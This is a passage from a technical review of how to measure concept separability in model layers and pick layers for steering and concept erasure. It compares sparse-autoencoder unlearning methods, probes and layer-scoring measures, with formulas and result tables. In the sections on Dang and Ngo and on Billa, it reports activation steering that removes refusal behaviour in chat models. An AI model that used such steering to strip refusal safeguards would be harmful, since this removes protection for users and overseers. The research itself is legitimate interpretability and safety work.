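1. Another language model rewrites the text about each target author in forms such as biographies, encyclopedia entries and questions. A translation model then translates the results into French, Spanish or German and back. Names, dates, titles and relationships stay the same.
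2. The SAE trains on activations from these texts, from texts about authors the model should remember, and from Wikipedia. A contrastive loss makes the sparse codes for one target author similar to each other and different from the codes for background text.
3. A selectivity score identifies the features that respond mainly to each target author.
4. While the language model runs, SCALPEL subtracts these features from its activations whenever they are active.

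The contrastive loss for token $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{A_i^+}{A_i^+ + A_i^-}, \qquad A_i^{\pm} = \sum_{j} e^{\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\tau}.$$

The sum for $A_i^+$ covers other tokens about the same author, and the sum for $A_i^-$ covers background tokens. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine of the angle between two sparse codes. Activation strengths are never negative, so a similarity of zero means that the two codes have no active features in common. Suppose there is one token of each kind and $\tau = 0.5$. The loss is 0.69 if token $i$ is equally similar to both, and 0.18 if its similarity is 0.9 to the token about the same author and 0.1 to the background token.

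The rewriting gives the SAE examples in which little stays constant except the facts about the author. Without it, the SAE might learn to recognise the benchmark's question-and-answer format. The background tokens never come from other target authors, so the loss does not train the SAE to distinguish those authors from one another. This suits a request to forget all of them, but several authors can share features, and removing a shared feature to forget one author might affect another.

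The full version of SCALPEL also splits the code into two blocks of features, one for what the texts have in common and one for what is specific to the target. Both blocks contribute to the reconstruction, but SCALPEL can remove features only from the second. The SAE can therefore use the first block for shared content such as grammar and format without making the removable features less specific.

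### How SCALPEL chooses features

The selectivity score of feature $q$ is

$$s_q = \frac{\mu_q(\text{target})}{\mu_q(\text{background})+\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_q$ is the feature's average activation strength multiplied by the length of its direction. Including the length prevents an SAE from changing the score by halving a direction's length and doubling its strength. A feature that is equally active on target and background text scores about 1. CLEAR's specificity mask, by contrast, can count the same feature as largely specific.

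A high score limits the average damage to other text. If every selected feature scores at least $s_{min}$, and SCALPEL subtracts the features with strength $\alpha$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{background}}\lVert \text{change}\rVert \le \frac{\alpha}{s_{min}}\sum_q \mu_q(\text{target}).$$

Raising the minimum score from 2 to 20 makes this bound ten times smaller for the same total activation on the target. The bound applies to the average, so some background tokens could still change a lot. It also doesn't limit how much the model's answers change.

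Zehavi and colleagues measured selectivity in Qwen, using activations they had not trained on. The similarity gap below is the average similarity between codes for the same author minus their average similarity to background codes.

| Training | Similarity gap | Average selectivity of the top five features |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction and sparsity | −0.01 | 1.9 |
| With a contrastive loss | 0.27 | 4.0 |
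| With a contrastive loss and a split code | 0.43 | 24.5 |

When the autoencoder was trained only for reconstruction, two passages about the same author had no more in common, on average, than a passage about that author and a background passage. Adding a contrastive loss improved the gap between these two kinds of pairs, which is unsurprising because the loss trains for it directly. Whether the model forgets the right authors is a more independent test.

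### What selective features did for forgetting

While tuning each method, Zehavi and colleagues calculated a margin from the model's probabilities for correct answers. They averaged the probabilities for retained authors and for a held-out set, then subtracted the probability for the target authors. The table shows the best margin for each method.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
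| Standard SAE | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.313 |
| Contrastive SAE | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.518 |
| Contrastive SAE with split code | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.509 | 0.517 | 0.527 |
| RMU | 0.531 | 0.526 | 0.524 |

Gradient Difference changes the model's weights so that it does worse on the target authors but keeps its performance on the others. RMU changes the weights to push activations for the target authors in a random direction. Both contrastive versions matched these methods without changing the weights, while the standard SAE did far worse in Qwen and Llama. The main benchmark, which repeated the whole process from five random starts, showed the same pattern.

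However, the split code raised selectivity in Qwen from 4.0 to 24.5 without improving the margin. The four best methods had almost identical margins, so the measure may have been close to its ceiling. Alternatively, features may need only moderate selectivity to be useful for forgetting.

Zehavi and colleagues tested 50 pairs of a feature and an author, removing one feature at a time. Pairs with higher selectivity scores generally preserved more knowledge of retained authors for the same amount of forgetting, though individual features did not always follow this pattern. The score does not depend on a feature's direction, so the merged parachute feature would also score high.

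Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL only on three small models and an artificial benchmark. The facts remain in the weights, so SCALPEL works only while its filter is running. They expect its advantage to be smaller for targets that already account for much of the variance. Because they kept the layer fixed, their results can't show whether better features would change which layer looks best.

### What separation costs in reconstruction

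A similar experiment on an image generator also measured the effect on reconstruction. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAEParate, which erases objects and artistic styles from a version of Stable Diffusion. The paper compares it with SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an SAE trained mainly for reconstruction.

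SAEParate trains on images with concept labels. Its contrastive loss pulls together the codes for images of the same concept and pushes apart the codes for different concepts. An image of a dog also contains background, so the method gives more weight to the parts of the image that the generator associates with the word "dog". Kim and colleagues added a hidden layer to the encoder because they thought a standard encoder was too limited to separate the concepts.

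They compared the two SAEs after the same number of training steps:

| | SAeUron | SAEParate |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| Cluster rate | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Centroid margin | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Agreement between images and prompts | 29.16 | 29.32 |

The cluster rate measures how reliably an example can be assigned to the right concept using each concept's average code. The centroid margin, despite its name, measures how similar those averages are, so lower is better. Reconstruction error rose by about a quarter, but the concepts became much easier to tell apart and the images matched their prompts about equally well. An engineer choosing between these SAEs by FVU would have picked the one with more entangled features.

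Kim and colleagues also tested the contrastive loss and the hidden layer separately. The table shows how often each version removed a target object and how often a classifier still recognised the other objects and the styles.

| Version | Target removal | Other objects | Styles | Cluster rate | Centroid margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 58.1% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Contrastive loss only | 83.8% | 95.2% | 91.6% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
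| Hidden layer only | 47.6% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Both | 95.6% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The centroid margin is a poor guide to erasure here. The contrastive loss alone barely changed the margin but raised removal by 26 points, while the hidden layer alone improved the margin but made removal worse. Both changes together improved the margin far more than either did alone. This fits the geometric argument, because the contrastive loss trains the SAE to separate the concepts and the hidden layer lets it use curved boundaries. The FVU comparison covers only the full method, so we can't tell how much of the extra error came from the contrastive loss.

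SAEParate improved most on SAeUron when Kim and colleagues erased combinations, such as dogs in a cartoon style, while trying to preserve other dogs and other cartoons. It averaged 94.5 per cent across measures of removal and preservation, compared with 56.9 per cent for SAeUron. Training SAeUron for longer did not help with single objects or styles, so extra training is unlikely to explain the difference. SAEParate also scored well above SAeUron on combinations when the researchers moved both SAEs to another layer.

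### How much depends on the labels?

SAEParate is less reliable on concepts outside its training data, although it still does better on them than SAeUron. When Kim and colleagues trained it on 25 of the 50 styles, it removed the other 25 styles 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 51.0 per cent for SAeUron. On the 25 training styles, the rates were 97.0 per cent for SAEParate and 99.8 per cent for SAeUron.

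The labels can be fairly coarse. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues labelled images of golden retrievers "forget" and images of 13 other breeds "retain", without naming the other breeds. SAEParate removed the golden retrievers every time and preserved the other breeds in 77.2 per cent of cases. SAeUron removed the golden retrievers in 75.0 per cent of cases and preserved the other breeds in only 33.1 per cent.

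Some improvement is possible without labels. A Matryoshka SAE reduced the centroid margin to 0.30 and raised target removal from 58.1 to 81.2 per cent. Adding SAEParate's changes reduced the margin to 0.02 and raised removal to 93.1 per cent. The Matryoshka improvement agrees with the SAEBench results, which also favoured Matryoshka SAEs over designs that reconstruct slightly better.

On a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, the trade-off was less favourable. SAEParate raised removal from 43.3 to 71.7 per cent, but preservation of other objects fell from 70.8 to 60.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues chose the layer for this test by separability, using a probe that distinguished 20 kinds of object. The probe's accuracy stayed fairly stable through the early and middle layers, then began to fall after about layer 14 of 24. This was a reason to avoid the late layers, but little reason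 to prefer layer 8, which they used, to other early or middle layers.

### Scoring features by how their activations overlap

The comparisons so far are between SAEs. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with the raw numbers in a language model's activations, which they call neurons. They argue that a neuron that responds to several concepts can still distinguish between them if it responds to each with a different strength.

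Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. For $k$ concepts, let $f_1,\dots,f_k$ be the distributions of one neuron's activation on examples of each concept, and let $M$ be their average. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}},$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the neuron behaves identically on every concept, $M$ is the same as each $f_i$ and the score is 0. If the distributions never overlap, the score is 1. As a simple case, suppose a neuron is either on or off, and it is on for 90 per cent of the examples of one concept and 10 per cent of the examples of another. The entropy of the mixture is 1 bit, the entropy of each part is 0.47, and the score is about 0.73. The score for a layer or an SAE is the average over all its neurons or features.

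Fereidouni and colleagues then used the distributions to erase concepts. Their method weakens an activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept, so values typical of other concepts change little. They measured selectivity as the fall in accuracy on the target concept minus the average fall on other concepts. Each cell below gives the separability score for Gemma-2-2B, followed by the selectivity of erasure.

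| Concepts | Raw neurons | 16k features, 285 active | 16k features, 116 active | 65k features, 197 active | 65k features, 93 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.22 | 0.55 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 0.30 |
| News topics | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.60 |
| Emotions | 0.32 / 0.05 | 0.39 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.41 / 0.25 | 0.45 / 0.23 |
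| Encyclopedia categories | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.68 / 0.40 |
| Named entities | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.62 / 0.51 |

SAE features had higher separability scores than raw neurons in every case, and erasure with them was almost always more selective. So training for reconstruction and sparsity does not make concepts harder to separate than they are in raw neurons. But the contrastive experiments show that an SAE can separate concepts more than this training does.

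Across both language models, the separability score correlated at 0.77 with the average selectivity of four methods that partly suppress activations. But this correlation pools raw neurons with SAEs, and the difference between the two groups accounts for some of it. Among the four Gemma SAEs, the score predicted selectivity much less well. The SAE with the highest separability had the most selective erasure for only one of the five sets of concepts. For parts of speech and news topics, the SAE with the lowest separability was the most selective.

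Sparsity seems to be part of the explanation. At a given dictionary size, the SAE with fewer active features had the higher separability score in all ten comparisons, but erasure with it was more selective in only three. With AURA, an older method that weakens each neuron by a fixed amount, the sparser SAE was more selective in six. The scoring rule may favour sparse codes, because a feature gets the maximum score if all its activations come from one concept, even if it is rarely active. Very sparse SAEs could also contain merged features, whose activation strengths can separate concepts well even though their directions mix them.

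## Which measures of separability are in use, and do they agree?

Researchers use at least six measures of separability to compare layers. The measures mostly agree that early layers separate concepts poorly, but they can disagree about which later layer is best. Some measures compare the average target activation with the average non-target activation, while others count how often a classifier gets individual examples wrong. A layer can do well on one kind and badly on the other.

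### Probe accuracy and AUC

The most direct measure of separability is how well a linear probe does on held-out examples. Researchers report the probe's accuracy or its AUC, $P\big(s(h^+) > s(h^-)\big)$, where $s$ is the probe's score, $h^+$ is a random target activation and $h^-$ is a random non-target activation. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the choice of threshold doesn't affect it. AUC doesn't show whether the probe's direction also carries other concepts.

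*A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) is an early example of ranking layers by probe accuracy and steering at the top few. Middle layers tended to work best.

The best evidence that AUC can be used to find a good layer for steering comes from *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026). The team wanted to steer Qwen3 models towards reasoning steps that make progress on a problem. They had another language model label candidate steps and took 2,000 of them, half making progress and half not. They averaged the activations over each step, compressed them with PCA, trained a probe on 80 per cent of the steps and measured its AUC on the rest.

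In the four models, AUC peaked at about 70, 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. When the team steered at different depths, performance peaked at the same depth as AUC in each model. Unrelated peaks would match in all four models only about once in 81 tries, even if both had to fall at 60, 70 or 80 per cent. But the models all belong to one family, and the experiment covers one concept.

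Compressing with PCA can discard a direction that separates the groups well, as in Chang's example. The layer would then get a low AUC even though the concept is easy to detect there.

### Distances between averages

To compare whole layers, researchers use a version of Fisher's ratio that adds up the variance in all directions, not just along one:

$$\mathcal{F}(\ell) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S_B^{(\ell)}}{\mathrm{tr}\,S_W^{(\ell)}}.$$

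Here $S_B$ is the covariance of the group averages, $S_W$ is the average covariance within the groups, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the variances along all the axes.

Lin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion2Skill*, computed this ratio for 27 emotions at seven layers of Qwen3-8B. They wanted to use the model's internal state to help an agent choose its next procedure, and they chose which layer to read by classification accuracy on validation data. This let them check the ratio against accuracy. Both peaked at layer 24, with a ratio of 2.08 and an accuracy of 37.2 per cent. But layer 20 had a higher ratio than layer 22 (1.52 against 1.21) and a much lower accuracy (21.7 against 30.5 per cent). One possible reason is that the ratio pools all the emotions, so it rises if a few of them move far from the rest, even if the others still overlap.

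For a single concept, Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, uses the distance between the two averages, scaled by the spread within the groups:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert \bar h_A - \bar h_B\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B\right)}} ,$$

where $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariances within the two groups. With two groups of equal size, $\mathcal{F}$ is exactly $S^2/4$, so the two measures always rank layers in the same order.

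Henry points out that $S$ divides by the variance in every direction, including those unrelated to the concept, so it is not Fisher's criterion for a single direction. Henry accepts this because $S$ needs no training and because estimating a full covariance matrix from a few hundred examples is unreliable.

Two layers can have the same $S$ even when the best classifier makes far fewer errors in one than in the other. In the two-dimensional layers E and F, for example, the averages of the two groups are 4 apart along $x$ and equal along $y$. Within each group, layer E has a variance of 4 along $x$ and 1 along $y$, while layer F has 1 along $x$ and 4 along $y$. The total variance is 5 in both layers, so both have $S = 4/\sqrt5 \approx 1.79$. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the best possible classifier uses only $x$. It gets 15.9 per cent of examples wrong in layer E and 2.3 per cent in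 layer F.

Real activations are prone to this problem because a single direction often accounts for most of the variance. If a direction unrelated to the target accounts for 97 per cent of the variance within the groups, $S$ is nearly six times lower than it would be without that direction, although the best classifier does equally well either way. $S$ could therefore rank a layer with such a direction and a layer without one in the wrong order.

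### Averages on opposite sides of zero

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a yes-or-no test. They choose one direction $\hat d$ for the whole network, taking the layer's difference between averages that best agrees with those of the other layers. They then steer at every layer where

$$\big(\mu_{pos}\cdot\hat d\big)\big(\mu_{neg}\cdot\hat d\big) < 0 ,$$

which means that the two averages lie on opposite sides of zero along $\hat d$.

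The test doesn't depend on how far apart the averages are or how much individual examples vary, so averages of 0.1 and −0.1 pass while averages of 1 and 7 fail. Adding the same vector to every activation at a layer could change the result without making the groups easier or harder to tell apart. The test makes some sense for this method because Dang and Ngo steer by rotating activations around zero. The position of zero shouldn't matter to someone who steers by adding a vector.

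Dang and Ngo tested the method by steering how often chat models refuse requests. In three models, steering at the selected layers changed the behaviour on 68 to 85 per cent of test prompts, according to one automatic classifier. Steering at every layer changed it on 28 to 55 per cent, and steering at the first half, the second half or a random half of the layers changed it on at most 24 per cent. Every layer includes the selected ones, so the extra layers must have interfered. However, Dang and Ngo tuned the angle of rotation for their own selection of layers and then used the same angle for the other selections, which favours their method.

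### LayerNavigator: discriminability plus consistency

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, choose layers for steering without having to test them one by one. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between paired positive and negative activations. As Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, describe it, LayerNavigator's score is the sum of two terms:

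$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell, \qquad D_\ell = \frac{\text{scatter between groups along } v}{\text{total scatter along } v}, \qquad C_\ell = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \cos(\delta_i, v).$$

$\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$. The first term, discriminability, measures how well the groups separate along the steering vector. When the groups are the same size, it equals $d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so it ranks layers in the same order as $d'$ along $v$. The second term, consistency, measures whether the pairs all differ in the same direction.

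Discriminability and consistency can disagree strongly. Suppose three negative prompts have activations of 0, 10 and 20 along a line because they describe different scenes, and adding a parachute moves each of them by 2. The consistency is 1 because every pair differs in the same way, but the discriminability is only about 0.015 because the groups overlap almost completely. In another layer, the groups might separate perfectly along $v$ with a shift of 2, while each pair also differs by 10 in some unrelated direction. The discriminability is then 1 and the consistency about 0.2. The sums are 1.01 for the first layer and 1.20 for the second, so LayerNavigator would choose the second, although a single vector describes what a parachute does to each prompt only in the first.

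The next table shows the measures for layers E and F and for a third layer, G, whose averages are further apart but both positive.

| | Layer E | Layer F | Layer G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages along $x$ | −2 and 2 | −2 and 2 | 1 and 7 |
| Variance along $x$ and $y$ | 4 and 1 | 1 and 4 | 4 and 1 |
| Henry's $S$ | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.68 |
| AUC of the best probe | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| Errors of the best classifier | 15.9% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
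| LayerNavigator's $D$ | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Averages on opposite sides of zero | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone using $S$ would choose layer G, while someone using AUC or discriminability would choose layer F. The opposite-sign test would reject G and accept E, which has the highest error rate of the three.

Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which layer to steer. They used six tasks in which steering should make a model's answers fit a given persona. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the intended answer after steering at one layer.

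| Model | No steering | Random layer | Discriminability alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 |

Discriminability alone beat a random layer in only two of the five models. LayerNavigator beat it in all five, so the consistency term seems to matter, though the margin in Qwen-7B was just 0.02 points.

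Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TopoSteer, scores a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the pair differences. The more the differences vary from pair to pair, the higher the score. They prove that if the averages stay fixed while individual examples vary more, TopoSteer's score rises and discriminability falls. Yet TopoSteer did better than LayerNavigator in three models and worse in two. With 100 test examples per task, most of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

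### A score based on attention

OrthoEraser, a method for erasing concepts from image generators, chooses its layer without comparing activations at all. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, use the attention weights, which determine how much information each word takes from the others. For $N$ pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts, the score is

$$SS(\ell) = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\big[SA_k(\ell) - CD_k(\ell)\big].$$

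$SA$ is the average attention weight between the sensitive words and the nouns they describe. $CD$ measures how much attention for the remaining words differs between the sensitive prompt and its harmless counterpart. The score is highest in the layer where the sensitive words interact most with their nouns and the rest of the prompt is least disturbed.

The score subtracts two quantities on different scales. The average attention weight, $SA$, is at most 1 and usually far smaller, while the change in attention, $CD$, can be as large as 2. If one layer has an $SA$ of 0.10 and a $CD$ of 0.30, and another has 0.02 and 0.05, the second layer scores higher (−0.03 against −0.20), although its sensitive words interact with their nouns only a fifth as much. Attention weights also show how much information moves between words but not what that information is.

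In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score was highest at layer 10. Without erasure, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in a set of test images. Erasing at layer 10 left 5, compared with 17 at layer 9 and 24 at layer 3. This ranking supports the score, but layer 9 had more than three times as many detections as layer 10 despite a similar score. Shi's team tested only these three layers and reported no measure of damage to the images for layers 3 and 9.

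### When a high score means little

Many concepts are so easy to detect that probes are almost perfect at most layers. If a probe makes 4 errors on 1,000 test prompts at one layer and 5 at another, the difference is well within chance, since a count of 5 typically varies by about 2. The nearly equal probe errors in the later blocks of CLEAR's text encoder may be an example. Harder negative examples would help distinguish between layers, as would a measure such as $d'$, which keeps rising after the probe has stopped making mistakes.

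Probes can also overfit. A linear probe on $d$ numbers can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to $d+1$ examples in general position. Zhang and colleagues had 1,600 training steps, but activations in their models hold 2,048 to 5,120 numbers. Without compression and a penalty on large weights, their probe could have fitted the training data perfectly at every layer. Testing on held-out examples solves this, but the scores are still somewhat noisy. With 200 test examples of each kind, an AUC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.02, and picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour a layer that scored well by chance.

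Measures based on averages can also overfit, even though they involve no training. Two groups that don't differ at all will still have slightly different averages by chance, and each example pulls its own group's average towards itself. Computing discriminability on the same examples that produced the steering vector therefore gives too high a score. With 700 examples per group and no real difference, the score would be about 0.05 if the variance were spread evenly over 70 directions and about 0.33 if it were spread evenly over 700. This error favours layers with a higher effective dimension, whatever the concept. Computing the vector on half of the examples and the score on the other half avoids it.

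Easy negatives cause a different problem, because a probe can separate the groups by something other than the concept. Dang and Ngo took their positive prompts from one public collection and their negative prompts from another, and the two probably differ in style and topic as well as in whether a model should refuse. In Henry's data, credible and non-credible texts were sometimes separable in the first layer or two, perhaps because they use different words. Henry looked for direct evidence of this in the models' word encodings but found none.

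The format of the examples can also affect the activations. Nguyen and colleagues found a direction that reflected whether the answer was "yes" or "no", not the persona, presumably because the persona calls for "yes" to some questions and "no" to others. In their data, this direction added no information about the groups. If every positive example had ended in "yes", a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting that word.

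### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a good probe result reflects the network or just the probe's ability to memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by learning which word has which label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

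Suppose a probe for parts of speech is 97 per cent accurate at layer 4 and 95 per cent at layer 9, while the control probe is 90 per cent accurate at layer 4 and 65 per cent at layer 9. The probe is more accurate at layer 4, but its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy and the control probe's, is only 7 points there, compared with 30 at layer 9. Hewitt and Liang found a similar reversal in ELMo, an early language model, where probes for parts of speech were slightly more accurate on the first layer but much more selective on the second.

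An engineer could adapt this to parachutes by giving each type of scene a random label, for example "positive" for all deserts and "negative" for all harbours, and testing the probe on new prompts with the same scenes. High accuracy would mean the probe can easily learn arbitrary facts about the scenery. The labels must depend on something that recurs, because a separate random label for each new prompt would be impossible to predict.

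Control tasks don't solve the problem of easy negatives. A probe that detects the style of a dataset instead of the concept could still be very selective, because the activations do encode the style. To rule that out, an engineer needs closely matched pairs or a second negative set from a different source.

### Concepts that no flat boundary can separate

Most of these measures rely on a flat boundary, or a difference between averages, to separate the concept. Suppose a layer has two features, each on or off, and the concept is present when exactly one of them is on. The positive examples are at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the negative ones are at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Both groups have an average of $(0.5, 0.5)$, so Henry's $S$, Fisher's ratio and the difference between averages that would be used for steering are all zero. No linear probe can get all four points right, but a small network with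 one hidden layer can separate the groups perfectly.

It is unclear how often this happens with real concepts, but language models don't always represent a concept along a single line. Henry cites work that found circular representations of concepts related to time, and other work that found several directions involved in refusal.

Using a nonlinear probe at every layer would find such concepts, but more flexible probes can memorise more easily, so control tasks become more important. The result may also be less useful for choosing where to intervene. Adding a fixed vector moves every activation in the same direction, so in the example it would push some inputs towards the concept and others away from it. A linear measure is appropriate for that kind of steering, because the intervention can't cleanly change a concept that only a curved boundary can separate.

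### How the best layer varies

Henry's study is the most useful for comparing concepts because it applies the same measure to seven of them in 35 language models. In Pythia-1.4B, sentiment was most separable 42 per cent of the way through the network, while temporal order had two peaks, at 17 and 50 per cent. Each concept had an average of 2.2 peaks per model, so reporting only the best layer often omits a second candidate.

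That average depends on how Henry counts peaks. The method accepts any peak that stands out by at least 0.5 per cent of the curve's maximum, and some peaks that small could be noise. It always finds at least one region, and for causation in GPT-2-XL that region covered all 48 layers. Henry also withdrew some claims in the corrected version of the paper, so results quoted from the first version may be out of date.

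Other studies found later peaks. For emotions, Lin and colleagues chose layers about two-thirds of the way through both of their models. They tested no layer before layer 16 of 36 in the smaller model or 18 of 40 in the larger one, so they could not have found an early peak. The SuperActivator study, which detects concepts from the few tokens that activate most strongly for them, reports peaks about 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the network for images. For text, the best layers were more spread out.

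These figures come from different models, measures and negative sets, so we can't tell from them how much of the variation is due to the concepts themselves. CLEAR's choices all come from one encoder and one measure, but each depends on a single run with its own SAE. A better test would compute several of these measures for the same concepts in the same network, on the same held-out examples. If they agreed on where each concept peaks, an engineer could use whichever is easiest to compute.

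## When does separability itself point to the wrong layer?

Separability points to the wrong layer when the direction that separates the concept has little influence on the rest of the computation. A probe can detect the concept almost perfectly even though editing along that direction leaves the output unchanged. Several experiments support this objection, the strongest to choosing layers by separability, though some support it less firmly than their main results suggest.

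### Reading a middle layer with the model's own output step

A language model turns its last activation into a prediction by multiplying it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Billa applied the same step to the activations at earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, and counted how often the correct token came out on top:

$$A_{lin}(\ell)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\Big[\arg\max_v \big(W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(i)})\big)_v=t_i\Big].$$

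Here $t_i$ is the correct next token for prompt $i$, and LayerNorm is a rescaling step. $A_{lin}$ is a kind of probe accuracy, but with an untrained probe. A trained probe can use any direction that separates the examples, while $A_{lin}$ counts only information that the model's output step can already extract.

The prompts came from five families, including sums ("2 + 5 =") and sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,"). For each family, Billa picked one answer and subtracted the average activation for prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with that answer. Billa then added the resulting vector to the activations for the other prompts, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

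In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, $A_{lin}$ was zero for all five families up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, it correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87. Both tend to rise with depth, which inflates these figures. With depth held constant, the correlation for all five families together was 0.51.

Billa also compared 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe or Asia and metal or wood. In five models, a concept's highest $A_{lin}$ correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts whose $A_{lin}$ exceeded 0.1 at some layer, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. These correlations are about which concepts an engineer can steer, not which layer to use.

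The explanation is fairly simple. Write $C$ for the rescaling followed by $W_U$. If $C$ is roughly linear, adding a steering vector $d$ gives

$$C(h+d)\approx C(h)+C(d),$$

so steering works only if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. This also explains one of the measure's failures. For even and odd numbers, $A_{lin}$ reached 0.27, but $C(d)$ ranked the token "odd" below 13,000th place in the vocabulary. Steering raised its probability by less than 0.01.

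### How badly did the trained probes do?

Billa also trained ordinary linear probes at every layer and steered at the layer where the probe was most accurate. The table shows the rise in the probability of the chosen answer for the three families with enough examples.

| Family | Best possible layer | Highest $A_{lin}$ | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
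| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 |

Billa concludes that a trained probe's accuracy is uninformative for steering. The sequences fit this conclusion well, but steering at the probe's layer gave 87 per cent of the best possible effect for arithmetic and 40 per cent for geography.

The probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer. Billa attributes this to the 2,304 numbers they could use, but the accuracy is for held-out prompts, where memorising the training examples doesn't help.

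The imbalance between the groups may be a better explanation. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the chosen answer, "November". If the probe had to tell these from the rest, as the comparison suggests, it could have been right 97.7 per cent of the time by always answering "no". The result would then show that raw accuracy can pick a useless layer, which is a weaker claim than saying that separability can. AUC would have been a fairer test, because always guessing the larger group doesn't improve it.

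For geography, $A_{lin}$ peaks at the last layer, where steering has only 0.1 per cent of its best effect. The table's perfect match depends on a rule that excludes that layer. Effect sizes also vary between the paper's comparisons. Steering the sequences at layer 24 raised the probability by 0.350 in one and 0.157 in another.

Separability was a better guide in Billa's refusal experiment. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well one direction separated 40 harmful prompts from 40 harmless ones. Across the eight layers where Billa tested steering, separability and the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.945. At layer 13 the direction separated the groups perfectly, and subtracting it stopped the model from refusing, so choosing the most separable layer would have worked. But a fairly separable layer can still be useless for steering. At layers 0 to 2, separability was already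 between 65 and 88 per cent, yet steering had no effect or the wrong one.

$A_{lin}$ couldn't have replaced separability in the refusal experiment, because it applies only to single-token answers. It also requires an output step that scores tokens, which the text encoder that CLEAR modifies doesn't have.

### What an edit needs besides a separable direction

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a more general account of why detectable concepts can be hard to control. They represent a concept by the tokens that express it. Let $r$ be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token, let $p$ be the model's output probabilities, and let $v$ be the vector added to the activation. The matrix $J$ describes how small changes in the activation alter the token scores, so the scores change by about $Jv$. Converting scores to probabilities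 gives

$$r^\top\Delta p \;\approx\; r^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)Jv \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_p(r,\,Jv).$$

The left side is the change in the total probability of the concept's tokens. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

$$r^\top\Delta p \;\approx\; \underbrace{\sigma_p(Jv)}_{\text{capacity}}\;\underbrace{\sigma_p(r)}_{\text{responsiveness}}\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv)}_{\text{alignment}} .$$

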